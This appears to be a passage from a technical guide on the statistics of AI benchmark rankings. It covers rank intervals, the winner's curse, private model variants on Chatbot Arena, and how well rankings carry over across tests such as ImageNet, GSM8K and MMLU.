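Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure for users who can't put even a rough weight on each metric. They first check whether majority votes give a consistent ranking. If not, they look for a system that beats every other. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it, and choose from this shortlist by what matters most to them, such as accuracy. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller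 than the full set. Users with minimum requirements need to apply them before the votes.

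## How sure can one be of a rank, or of the winner's score?

A benchmark usually gives each system a single rank, but a different sample of test items might have produced a different order. Some benchmarks publish a confidence interval for each score. That interval doesn't show which ranks a system could have, because a rank also depends on how well the other systems perform.

Suppose four new systems write replies to the same 1,000 customer messages, and any two of them disagree on 15% of the messages.

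| System | Score | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 82% | 79.6% to 84.4% |
| F | 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| G | 79% | 76.5% to 81.5% |
| H | 70% | 67.2% to 72.8% |

H has the widest interval, but it is almost certainly last. E has the narrowest, and its rank is less certain.

E's lead over G is statistically significant even though their intervals overlap, because the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict a test. E and G would have to be 4.9 points apart, because the rule adds their margins of error, as if chance had pushed the two scores by their full margins in opposite directions. A gap of 3.5 points would be enough if each system were scored on a separate set of 1,000 messages, and 2.4 points are enough when both are scored on the same messages, because much of the error cancels.

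### From pairwise tests to a rank interval

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to calculate an interval for the rank itself:

1. Test every pair of systems in both directions, once for whether E is better than F and once for whether F is better than E. Four systems need 12 tests. Each gives a p-value, which is small if the lead would be surprising between equal systems.
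2. Correct for the number of tests, since a few of them would otherwise come out significant by chance. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 12 tests and a 5% error rate, it compares the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large.
3. Count the significant results. With rank 1 as the best:

best possible rank = 1 + number of systems significantly better

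worst possible rank = number of systems − number of systems significantly worse

In the example, the three tests of whether E, F and G are better than H have p-values far below 0.001, so all three results are significant. The next smallest p-value is 0.007, for E against G. This is above Holm's threshold of 5%/9, or 0.0056, so the method stops there. The evaluator can therefore say only that H is worse than the other three. E, F and G could each rank anywhere from 1 to 3, and H ranks 4.

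This differs from the paired interval, which showed that E is better than G, because that interval came from a single comparison. Here the evaluator wants all four rank intervals to be right at the same time.

An evaluator who cares about only one system can use fewer tests. For E, they need three tests of whether another system is better and three of whether another is worse. Each set of three gets half of the 5% error rate, because each determines one end of the interval. Holm's method compares the p-values in a set, from smallest to largest, with 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025. H is significantly worse than E, and so is G, since its p-value of 0.007 is below 0.0125. F is not significantly worse, with a p-value of 0.051. Since two of the four systems are significantly worse than E, its worst possible rank is 4 − 2 = 2.

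| System | Rank interval for this system alone | Rank intervals for all four at once |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| F | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| G | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| H | 4 | 4 |

The two versions differ in their *coverage*, which is how often the intervals would contain the truth if the test were repeated. In the first version, each interval has a 95% chance of containing that system's true rank, so on a leaderboard of 100 systems about five intervals could be wrong. In the second, there is a 95% chance that none of the intervals is wrong.

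A company that was already using G before the test can use the first version to see where G stands. A reader who looks up whichever system came first needs the second, because the guarantee for a single system doesn't hold if the reader picks the system after seeing the results. (If two systems are exactly tied, both versions count an interval as correct only if it contains every rank the tied systems could share.)

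### What counts as one observation

A paired test uses a list of differences between two systems, and the evaluator has to decide what unit each difference represents. In the example, the unit was one message. Neuhof and Benjamini show how much this choice can matter on MMLU. They sampled 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and used published answers from 15 language models to each question under 100 prompt wordings, which gives 570,000 answers per model.

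They calculated rank intervals for single models in three ways:

| One observation is | Observations | Rank intervals | The result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | One rank for each model | These questions and wordings only |
| The average for one subject | 57 | Many overlap, and three models could be fourth | New subjects, with the same wordings |
| The average for one prompt wording | 100 | Much the same as for single answers | New wordings of the same questions |

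The three analyses give the same average difference between two models but different estimates of its error. Suppose one model leads another by 1 point, and its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the evaluator treats each subject as one observation, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the lead isn't significant. If the evaluator treats all 570,000 answers as independent, and the models disagree on 16% of them, the margin is 0.1 points and the lead looks certain.

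The answers aren't independent, though, because each model answers the same question 100 times. This is an extreme case of the problem with related items described in an earlier section.

The intervals are wider for subjects because the models' relative performance varied more between subjects than between wordings, not just because there were fewer observations. When Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the prompt analysis with only 57 wordings, the results stayed about the same.

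Most leaderboard readers want to know which model would do better on other material, so subjects are usually the better choice. But MMLU's 57 subjects are not a random sample of all subjects, so the intervals apply to new subjects only if the new subjects resemble those 57.

An evaluator can also rank the models within one subject. In clinical knowledge, the models fell into several distinct groups, but in virology hardly any differences were significant when each question was treated as an observation. Neuhof and Benjamini then removed 27 subjects in which at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three, and ranked the models on the other 30. Because they used the same data to choose the subjects and to rank the models, they divided the 5% error rate between the two steps. Such a ranking describes only subjects on which models differ, so a user who works in virology would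 learn little from it about which model to choose.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so its results may not hold for generated text. Prompt wording could matter more when a system determines the length, tone and format of its answer. The method still applies, because it requires only a score for each system on each observation, and that score can be a human rating. Evaluators also still need to choose the observations carefully. For example, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that systems were given whole documents with several paragraphs to translate. Paragraphs from one document share a topic and a style, so an evaluator who wants to know how the systems would rank on new documents should average the scores within each document before running the statistical test.

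Generated text also needs a judge, and a rank interval doesn't allow for the judge's bias.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough observations, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. To ignore trivial differences, the evaluator can set a *margin of indifference*, the largest difference that doesn't matter to users in practice. The evaluator then tests whether one system is better than another by more than this margin, and counts the results as before.

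When Neuhof and Benjamini tried a margin of 2 percentage points on MMLU, the rank intervals overlapped in all three analyses, including the one with 570,000 answers, which had given every model its own rank without a margin. With the same margin in the four-system example, E's 3-point lead over G is no longer significant. E, F and G could each rank from 1 to 3, even in the version for single systems, and H is still last.

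The margin should depend on the decision. For the company described earlier, which spends $2 on rewriting each bad reply, a difference of 2 points over 100,000 replies costs $4,000. If that is less than the cost of switching systems, 2 points is a sensible margin. The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, or estimate it from separate data. Otherwise, it is easy to pick a margin that gives the preferred system a clear lead.

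Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are within the margin of each other. Showing that takes a separate test, like the one for compressed models in an earlier section.

### Why the top score is too high

A benchmark's winner is usually a good system that also got lucky, so its score tends to be higher than its true level. Suppose ten systems all have a true level of 80%, and each is tested on its own 400 items. Each score then has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected top score is 80 + 1.54 × 2, or about 83%.

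Reporting whichever score turns out highest introduces bias, even though no single system's score is biased before the test. The usual 95% interval doesn't account for this bias. In this example, it would miss the winner's true score in roughly a quarter of tests, rather than the expected one in 20.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper with introducing a version of it for decisions, the "optimizer's curse", and distinguishes finding the best option from estimating its value. A team that must use one of the ten systems loses nothing by picking the top scorer, since all ten are equally good. But in more than four out of five tests, a buyer who requires a level of 82% would find at least one system that appears to meet it, although none does.

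The size of the bias depends on several things:

- With two equal systems the expected top score is 81.1%, and with 50 it is 84.5%.
- With 1,600 items per system, the standard error halves and the expected top score of ten falls to 81.5%.
- If the systems share their items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected top score is 82.2%, because the error they share doesn't help to decide the winner.
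- If one system is far better than the rest, it wins almost every time, and its score has almost no bias.

### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new items and report only the new score. The new items weren't used to choose the winner, so the new score is correct on average. In the example, this would add 400 judgements to the 4,000 already collected.

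If no new items are available, the evaluator can choose the winner with half of the items and estimate its level with the other half. This makes the estimate valid but the choice less reliable. For example, if system A has a level of 80% and system B has a level of 76%, A outscores B in about 91% of tests when each answers a separate set of 400 items, but in only about 83% when each answers 200.

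A third option is to use every item for both purposes and widen the interval. The traditional way is to calculate an interval for every system, each wide enough for all of them to be right at once, and then use the winner's. With ten systems, each gets a 99.5% interval, and the interval around a top score of 83% grows from 3.7 points on either side to 5.3.

That is wider than necessary if some of the systems never had a real chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) concentrates the correction on the close contenders. For each set of true levels that could have produced the observed scores, systems far below the best in that set use almost none of the error allowance, so the intervals for the others can be narrower. If one system is far ahead, its interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one. The method works even when nobody knows how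 the systems' errors are related, as on leaderboards where one vote affects two systems.

It can also show which systems might truly be the best. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to Chatbot Arena data with a 90% guarantee. ChatGPT-4o came first by both win rate and Bradley–Terry score. It was the only model that could have been the true best by Bradley–Terry score, but six models could have been by win rate, compared with nine under the traditional correction. One of the six was an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because a plain win rate doesn't account for the strength of a model's opponents.

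These guarantees are averages over all the systems that might have won. Suppose one system wins 90% of the time, and the interval for its score is right in 99% of those cases. A second system wins the other 10% of the time, and its interval is right in only 59% of those cases. Overall, the winner's interval is right 95% of the time. That may be enough for a website that reports the current leader's score every month, whichever system that is. It doesn't help a buyer who is about to sign a contract for the second system, because the interval is right only 59% of the time when that system wins.

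Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, give intervals with a 95% guarantee for the score of the system that won. They choose the winner at random, giving systems with higher scores much better odds. Because they know the odds exactly, they can calculate how the selection distorts the winner's score and correct for it.

In simulations, choosing by lottery worked almost as well as taking the highest scores, and much better than splitting the data. In simulated pairwise comparisons between closely matched systems, an older method with the same kind of guarantee gave intervals about twice as long. But the lottery will sometimes pass over the top scorer, which would be hard to explain on a public leaderboard. Fresh items avoid that problem if the evaluator can get them.

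### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

All these corrections require knowing how many systems competed, but some competitors on a public leaderboard may be hidden. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million battles on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, and found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only one. It reports that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that the one it released entered the leaderboard in second place. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

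To measure how much luck could add, researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval extended about 20 points either side of the score, and two identical models with errors that large would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise.

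The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates that a rating has a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, so publishing the best of 50 identical variants would add about 18 points. Its formula gives an upper limit rather than an average. For the ten systems at 80%, it would give a top score of 84.3%, while the expected top score is 83.1%. For 50 identical variants, the average gain is about 14 points, which is closer to the 11 points Arena found in its own simulation. Neighbours among the top ten models in the July 2025 example from an earlier section were about 7 points apart on average, so 11 points could move a model up one or two places.

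If the variants differ in quality, the best score rises further. The paper gives a lift of about 56 points for 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20. (Its simulated results are less clear, because it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another.) Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that such a lift is partly luck and partly a real gain, because the developer has found a better model, and helping developers do that is what a benchmark is for.

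Under the paper's assumptions, the average lift for 50 variants is about 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck. The winner's published rating is therefore more accurate when the variants differ than when they are identical, because real differences have more influence on which one wins. Arena is right that most of the lift would be an improvement in how much its voters like the model. A developer that could submit only one variant would still be at a disadvantage, since it couldn't make the same improvement. Arena says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

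Arena also pointed out that a released model keeps collecting votes, so the effect of luck on its rating shrinks. This is the remedy of using fresh items, but it works slowly if the rating still includes the old votes. A model that starts with 3,000 votes and 11 points of luck would still have 5.5 points of luck after another 3,000 votes. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena planned to mark the model's rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The model in this example would still have 6.6 points of luck by then, unless Arena calculated its rating from the fresh votes alone.

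Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address testing dozens of models and publishing the best. He said the withheld scores would help the public judge how good each company is at building models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Publishing the scores would also let outsiders correct the winner's rating for the number of attempts.

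More votes don't solve some of the other problems the paper describes. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Their ratings depend on past requests, and users now ask for different things. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. A rank interval calculated from the votes would not show this, because the calculation assumes that every model faced the same kind of request.

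## Do rankings carry over to new tests better than scores do?

A rank interval shows how much a ranking might change with new items of the same kind. Benchmark users usually want to apply the result to other material, other tasks or their own customers. The best-known evidence that rankings carry over better than scores comes from image classification, in which a program names the object in a photograph.

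In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and crowd workers checked them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. Five of the models show the pattern:

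| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The winner changed, but the leading models were so close that chance could have reordered them. Chance can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the 95% interval for each new score extends only about one point either side. It also doesn't seem that developers had tuned their models too closely to the old images. If they had, accuracy should have fallen most for the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, but it fell least for those models.

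Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test how much image choice matters, they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, selecting images by the share of workers who had recognised the object in them. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 12 points lower on one set, 3 points lower on another and 2 points higher on the third. All three sets had correct labels, so a detail of image selection that few users would notice could change average accuracy by 14 points.

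### Why a shared shift keeps the order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each system has one number for its skill, s, and each item has one number for its difficulty, t. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties themselves follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, then:

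accuracy = Φ((s − m)/√(1 + σ²))

A new test has a different m and σ, but both are the same for every system. Since Φ is an increasing function, the more skilled system still scores higher.

Suppose systems A and B score 80% and 76%, and a harder test lowers the value inside Φ by 0.5 for both. Their scores fall to 63% and 58%. On a test that is easier by the same amount, they rise to 91% and 89%. A stays ahead of B on both tests, but the scores change by 11 to 18 points, and the 4-point gap becomes about 5 points on the harder test and about 2 on the easier one.

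The model depends on one number being enough to describe a system. In an earlier section, system D fell from first place to last when the share of hard messages rose, so one number wasn't enough to describe it. One number may have been enough for the ImageNet models because they had all learned the same task, mostly from the same training images, but language models have much less in common.

### The same experiment with language models

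In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics in which models write out a solution and a program checks the final number. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems of matching difficulty. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder.

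Some models lost up to 8 points on the new test, while the leading models of the time lost almost nothing. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at nearly every size. Models with large losses also tended to assign a high probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

The two experiments are easier to compare if the change in a system's level is split in two:

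new level of A = old level of A + shared shift + A's own shift

Rankings don't always carry over to new tests better than scores do. They did on ImageNet, where all the models' scores changed by a similar, large amount. On the mathematics problems, there was almost no shift common to all models, but individual models' scores changed by anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 points. A model that scored 75% and lost 8 points would fall behind one that scored 70% and lost none. The leading models' scores, however, carried over almost unchanged.

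### Benchmarks that rank the same models differently

Rankings carry over only partly from one benchmark to another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on every pair of 24 benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% for random rankings.

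Choosing a benchmark on the same subject helped less than one might expect. The average was 0.61 among five question-answering benchmarks and 0.55 between two mathematics benchmarks. One mathematics benchmark required a written solution, while the other checked which of several given answers had the highest probability under the model.

Rankings can agree much more closely. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.88 between two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AMC 22-24, and 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath. The two studies tested different models, so the similarity of the tasks may not be the only reason for the closer agreement.

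Benchmarks that share a label don't reliably rank models the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated. For example, the ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation doesn't prove either benchmark invalid, because two benchmarks can define a concept in different but reasonable ways. But a buyer who needs an unbiased system can't assume that a ranking on one bias test will hold on another.

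### Unequal preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose that the disagreement arises because developers prepare their models for a given test to different degrees. A developer can do this without leaked questions, for example by including practice questions in the training data or choosing the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores.

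They compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and the rest after, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

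Models with more training computation still scored higher after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have hidden real differences by making every model equally good, but it did not.

Another experiment kept the questions the same and changed only the format. ARC and HellaSwag normally check which answer a model finds the most probable continuation of the text. The researchers rewrote them so that the model saw all the options and had to pick one, as on MMLU. These are the differences between newer and older models, in points:

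| Test | Usual format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format but were 11 to 12 points ahead on multiple choice. Most of that lead seems to come from practice with multiple choice, since a model that knew more should have done better in both formats.

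Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became common practice.

### Train before test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied the same remedy to all 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each of the 61 models separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 training examples, before testing it. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, which asks for short written answers, had an average tau with the other benchmarks of 0.23 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after.

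The new rankings order models by what the researchers call potential, which is how well a model performs after fine-tuning on the task. This is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data. A company that will use a model as released needs to know how it performs without further fine-tuning, and giving every model the same fine-tuning removes the differences in preparation that the company's customers would notice.

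The method is also not always practical, because fine-tuning adds to the cost, many benchmarks have no training examples, and some commercial developers don't make it easy to fine-tune their models. The study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Only two of the 24 benchmarks, NQ-Open and GSM8K, required models to write answers, so the result may not hold for summaries or translations.

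After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Models trained with more computation tended to rank higher on this factor. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and different tests tend to rank models that far apart in size the same way. The range of sizes can't explain why agreement rose, because the models were the same before and after fine-tuning, but it probably helps explain why agreement ended up so high.

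### How old and weak models inflate agreement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reports a median Spearman's correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection, but warns that the figure depends on which models were tested. METR Time Horizons includes results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could differ more from other benchmarks' rankings. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

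Two benchmarks' rankings can correlate fairly well even when one gives no information about which new model is best on the other. Suppose both benchmarks test the same five old models and five new ones. Every new model beats every old one on both, but within each group the two orders are unrelated. Of the 45 pairs of models, both benchmarks order all 25 old-new pairs the same way, along with about half of the other 20. Tau is then about (35 − 10)/45, or 0.56, which is higher than the average of 0.52 in the study of 24 benchmarks.

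Real data on generated text show the same effect. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) compares an automatic score with a native speaker's rankings of open-ended answers in Khmer. The two agreed on 97.4% of pairs that set a leading model against a small one, but on only 59.8% of pairs of leading models. The overall figure of 87.9% would mislead someone who wanted to choose between the leaders. (Only one person judged the answers, to 40 questions.)

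*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores on five standard benchmarks predict which models give more helpful answers to open-ended requests. Reward models, which are programs trained to imitate human preferences, judged the answers. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the benchmarks ordered about 60% of pairs the same way as one of the reward models, but only 54% among those with at least 70 billion.

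The benchmark results contained more information than their plain average. When the researchers gave more weight to questions that predicted the judge's preferences among smaller models, accuracy for the largest models rose from 54% to 78%. With a different judge of helpfulness, it rose only from 48% to 62%.

The number of models compared also matters. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten when measuring agreement between benchmarks. Even with that study's 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true agreement is near zero, so a correlation of 0.5 could be chance.

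### Translation, summaries and chat

There is little direct evidence on whether rankings of translation or summarisation systems hold across different kinds of text, and much of it predates today's language models.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares statistical and neural translation systems on five kinds of text. When systems were tested on the kind of text they were trained on, neural systems did better on computing texts and subtitles, and statistical systems did better on law, medicine and the Koran. On unfamiliar kinds of text, neural systems did worse than statistical ones in almost all cases, sometimes by a wide margin. A law firm that relied on the subtitle ranking would therefore have chosen the worse type of system for its documents. The study shows that the ranking can depend on the kind of text, but because both types of system are now out of date,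 it doesn't show how often this happens today.

Studies of summarisation are small. *CDEvalSumm* (2020) tests 11 summarisers on five datasets, including datasets they were not trained on, and scores them with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (2023) adds human judgements, but has only six datasets, three annotators and three summarisers, and two unrelated rankings of three systems match perfectly one time in six.

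The ranking of summarisation systems can change even when their inputs and outputs stay the same. *References Matter* (2025) replaces the human-written reference summary with another person's summary of the same document. Under BLEU and ROUGE, the old and new rankings had only a very weak to moderate correlation. Some metrics that depend less on exact wording, such as BLEURT, gave more stable rankings.

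*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ranks nine versions of one Llama model, trained with different settings, on four chat benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.32. Without AlpacaEval it was 0.92, which implies that AlpacaEval's correlations with the other three averaged about −0.28. Someone who used AlpacaEval to choose the best settings would probably have done badly on the other benchmarks, although the disagreement doesn't show which benchmark is right.

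*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks models on conversations in European languages. Its ranking had a tau of 0.60 with LMArena's and 0.00 with one from BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. But the comparison included only five models, and a random order of five would reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time.

### Forecasting a test that nobody has run

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, discussed in the first section, GPT-5 predicted the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from written descriptions. The mean absolute error was 14.7 points for results collected from 2023 to 2024 and 14.8 for results from 2025. Predicting the average score for every test would have produced errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, so the descriptions helped, but an error of almost 15 points is too large for most decisions that depend on the score itself.

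As the first section noted, it was easier to forecast which of two parts of a test a model would score higher on than to forecast the scores themselves. The forecasts did not order two systems. Ordering was easiest when the true scores were far apart. Both parts came from the same paper and dataset and used the same metric and prompting method, so errors common to both forecasts would largely cancel. Forecasters with similar average errors could still differ widely in how often they ordered pairs correctly. Qwen3-32B's average error was about 5 points larger than GPT-5's, but its share of correctly ordered pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

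### When an order, a difference or a level carries over

The split between shared and own shifts gives a condition for each target:

- The order of A and B carries over if B doesn't gain on A by more than A's old lead. If A leads by 4 points, B's own shift can be up to 4 points better than A's.
- The difference carries over only if A and B have the same own shift.
- A's level carries over only if the shared shift and A's own shift add up to zero.

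These conditions apply to true levels, so a lead on the old test that could be due to chance does not reliably predict the order on a new one.

The condition for a ranking to carry over is the easiest to meet, but small shifts can still reverse the order of two close systems, just as small measurement errors can.

The difference between two systems' scores rarely carries over exactly to a new test. Even on ImageNet, better models lost slightly less accuracy than worse ones, so a 5-point lead on the old test became about 5.6 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the other benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the same lead became about 8.5 points.

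Old results alone can't show whether a level will carry over, because they contain no information about the shared shift. Someone has to test at least a few systems in the new setting. If these systems' old and new scores follow a clear pattern, it can supply estimates for the others. On ImageNet the pattern was:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the original test should therefore score about 68.6% on the new images. Such a formula is reliable only for systems like those used to fit it, as an earlier section showed for predictions of full-test scores.

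An evaluator can't observe every system's own shift, but large shifts are less likely when the systems have had similar preparation for both settings, the settings involve the same kind of work, language and answer format, and the metric treats the systems alike in both. Before relying on a ranking to choose between two leading systems, a buyer should check that it has carried over for systems that were equally close, because agreement across a wide range of models is weak evidence that the order of close ones will hold.

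*RehearsalBench* (2026) reports a ranking that carried over between closely matched settings. The benchmark tests how well models forecast the effects of changes in a company, and its ranking of 12 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. The benchmark's ranking identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for a ranking by price and 60% for LMArena's general text leaderboard, among the pairs that leaderboard covered. But leaving out two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73, and the models' scores on the real changes didn't differ significantly from one another.
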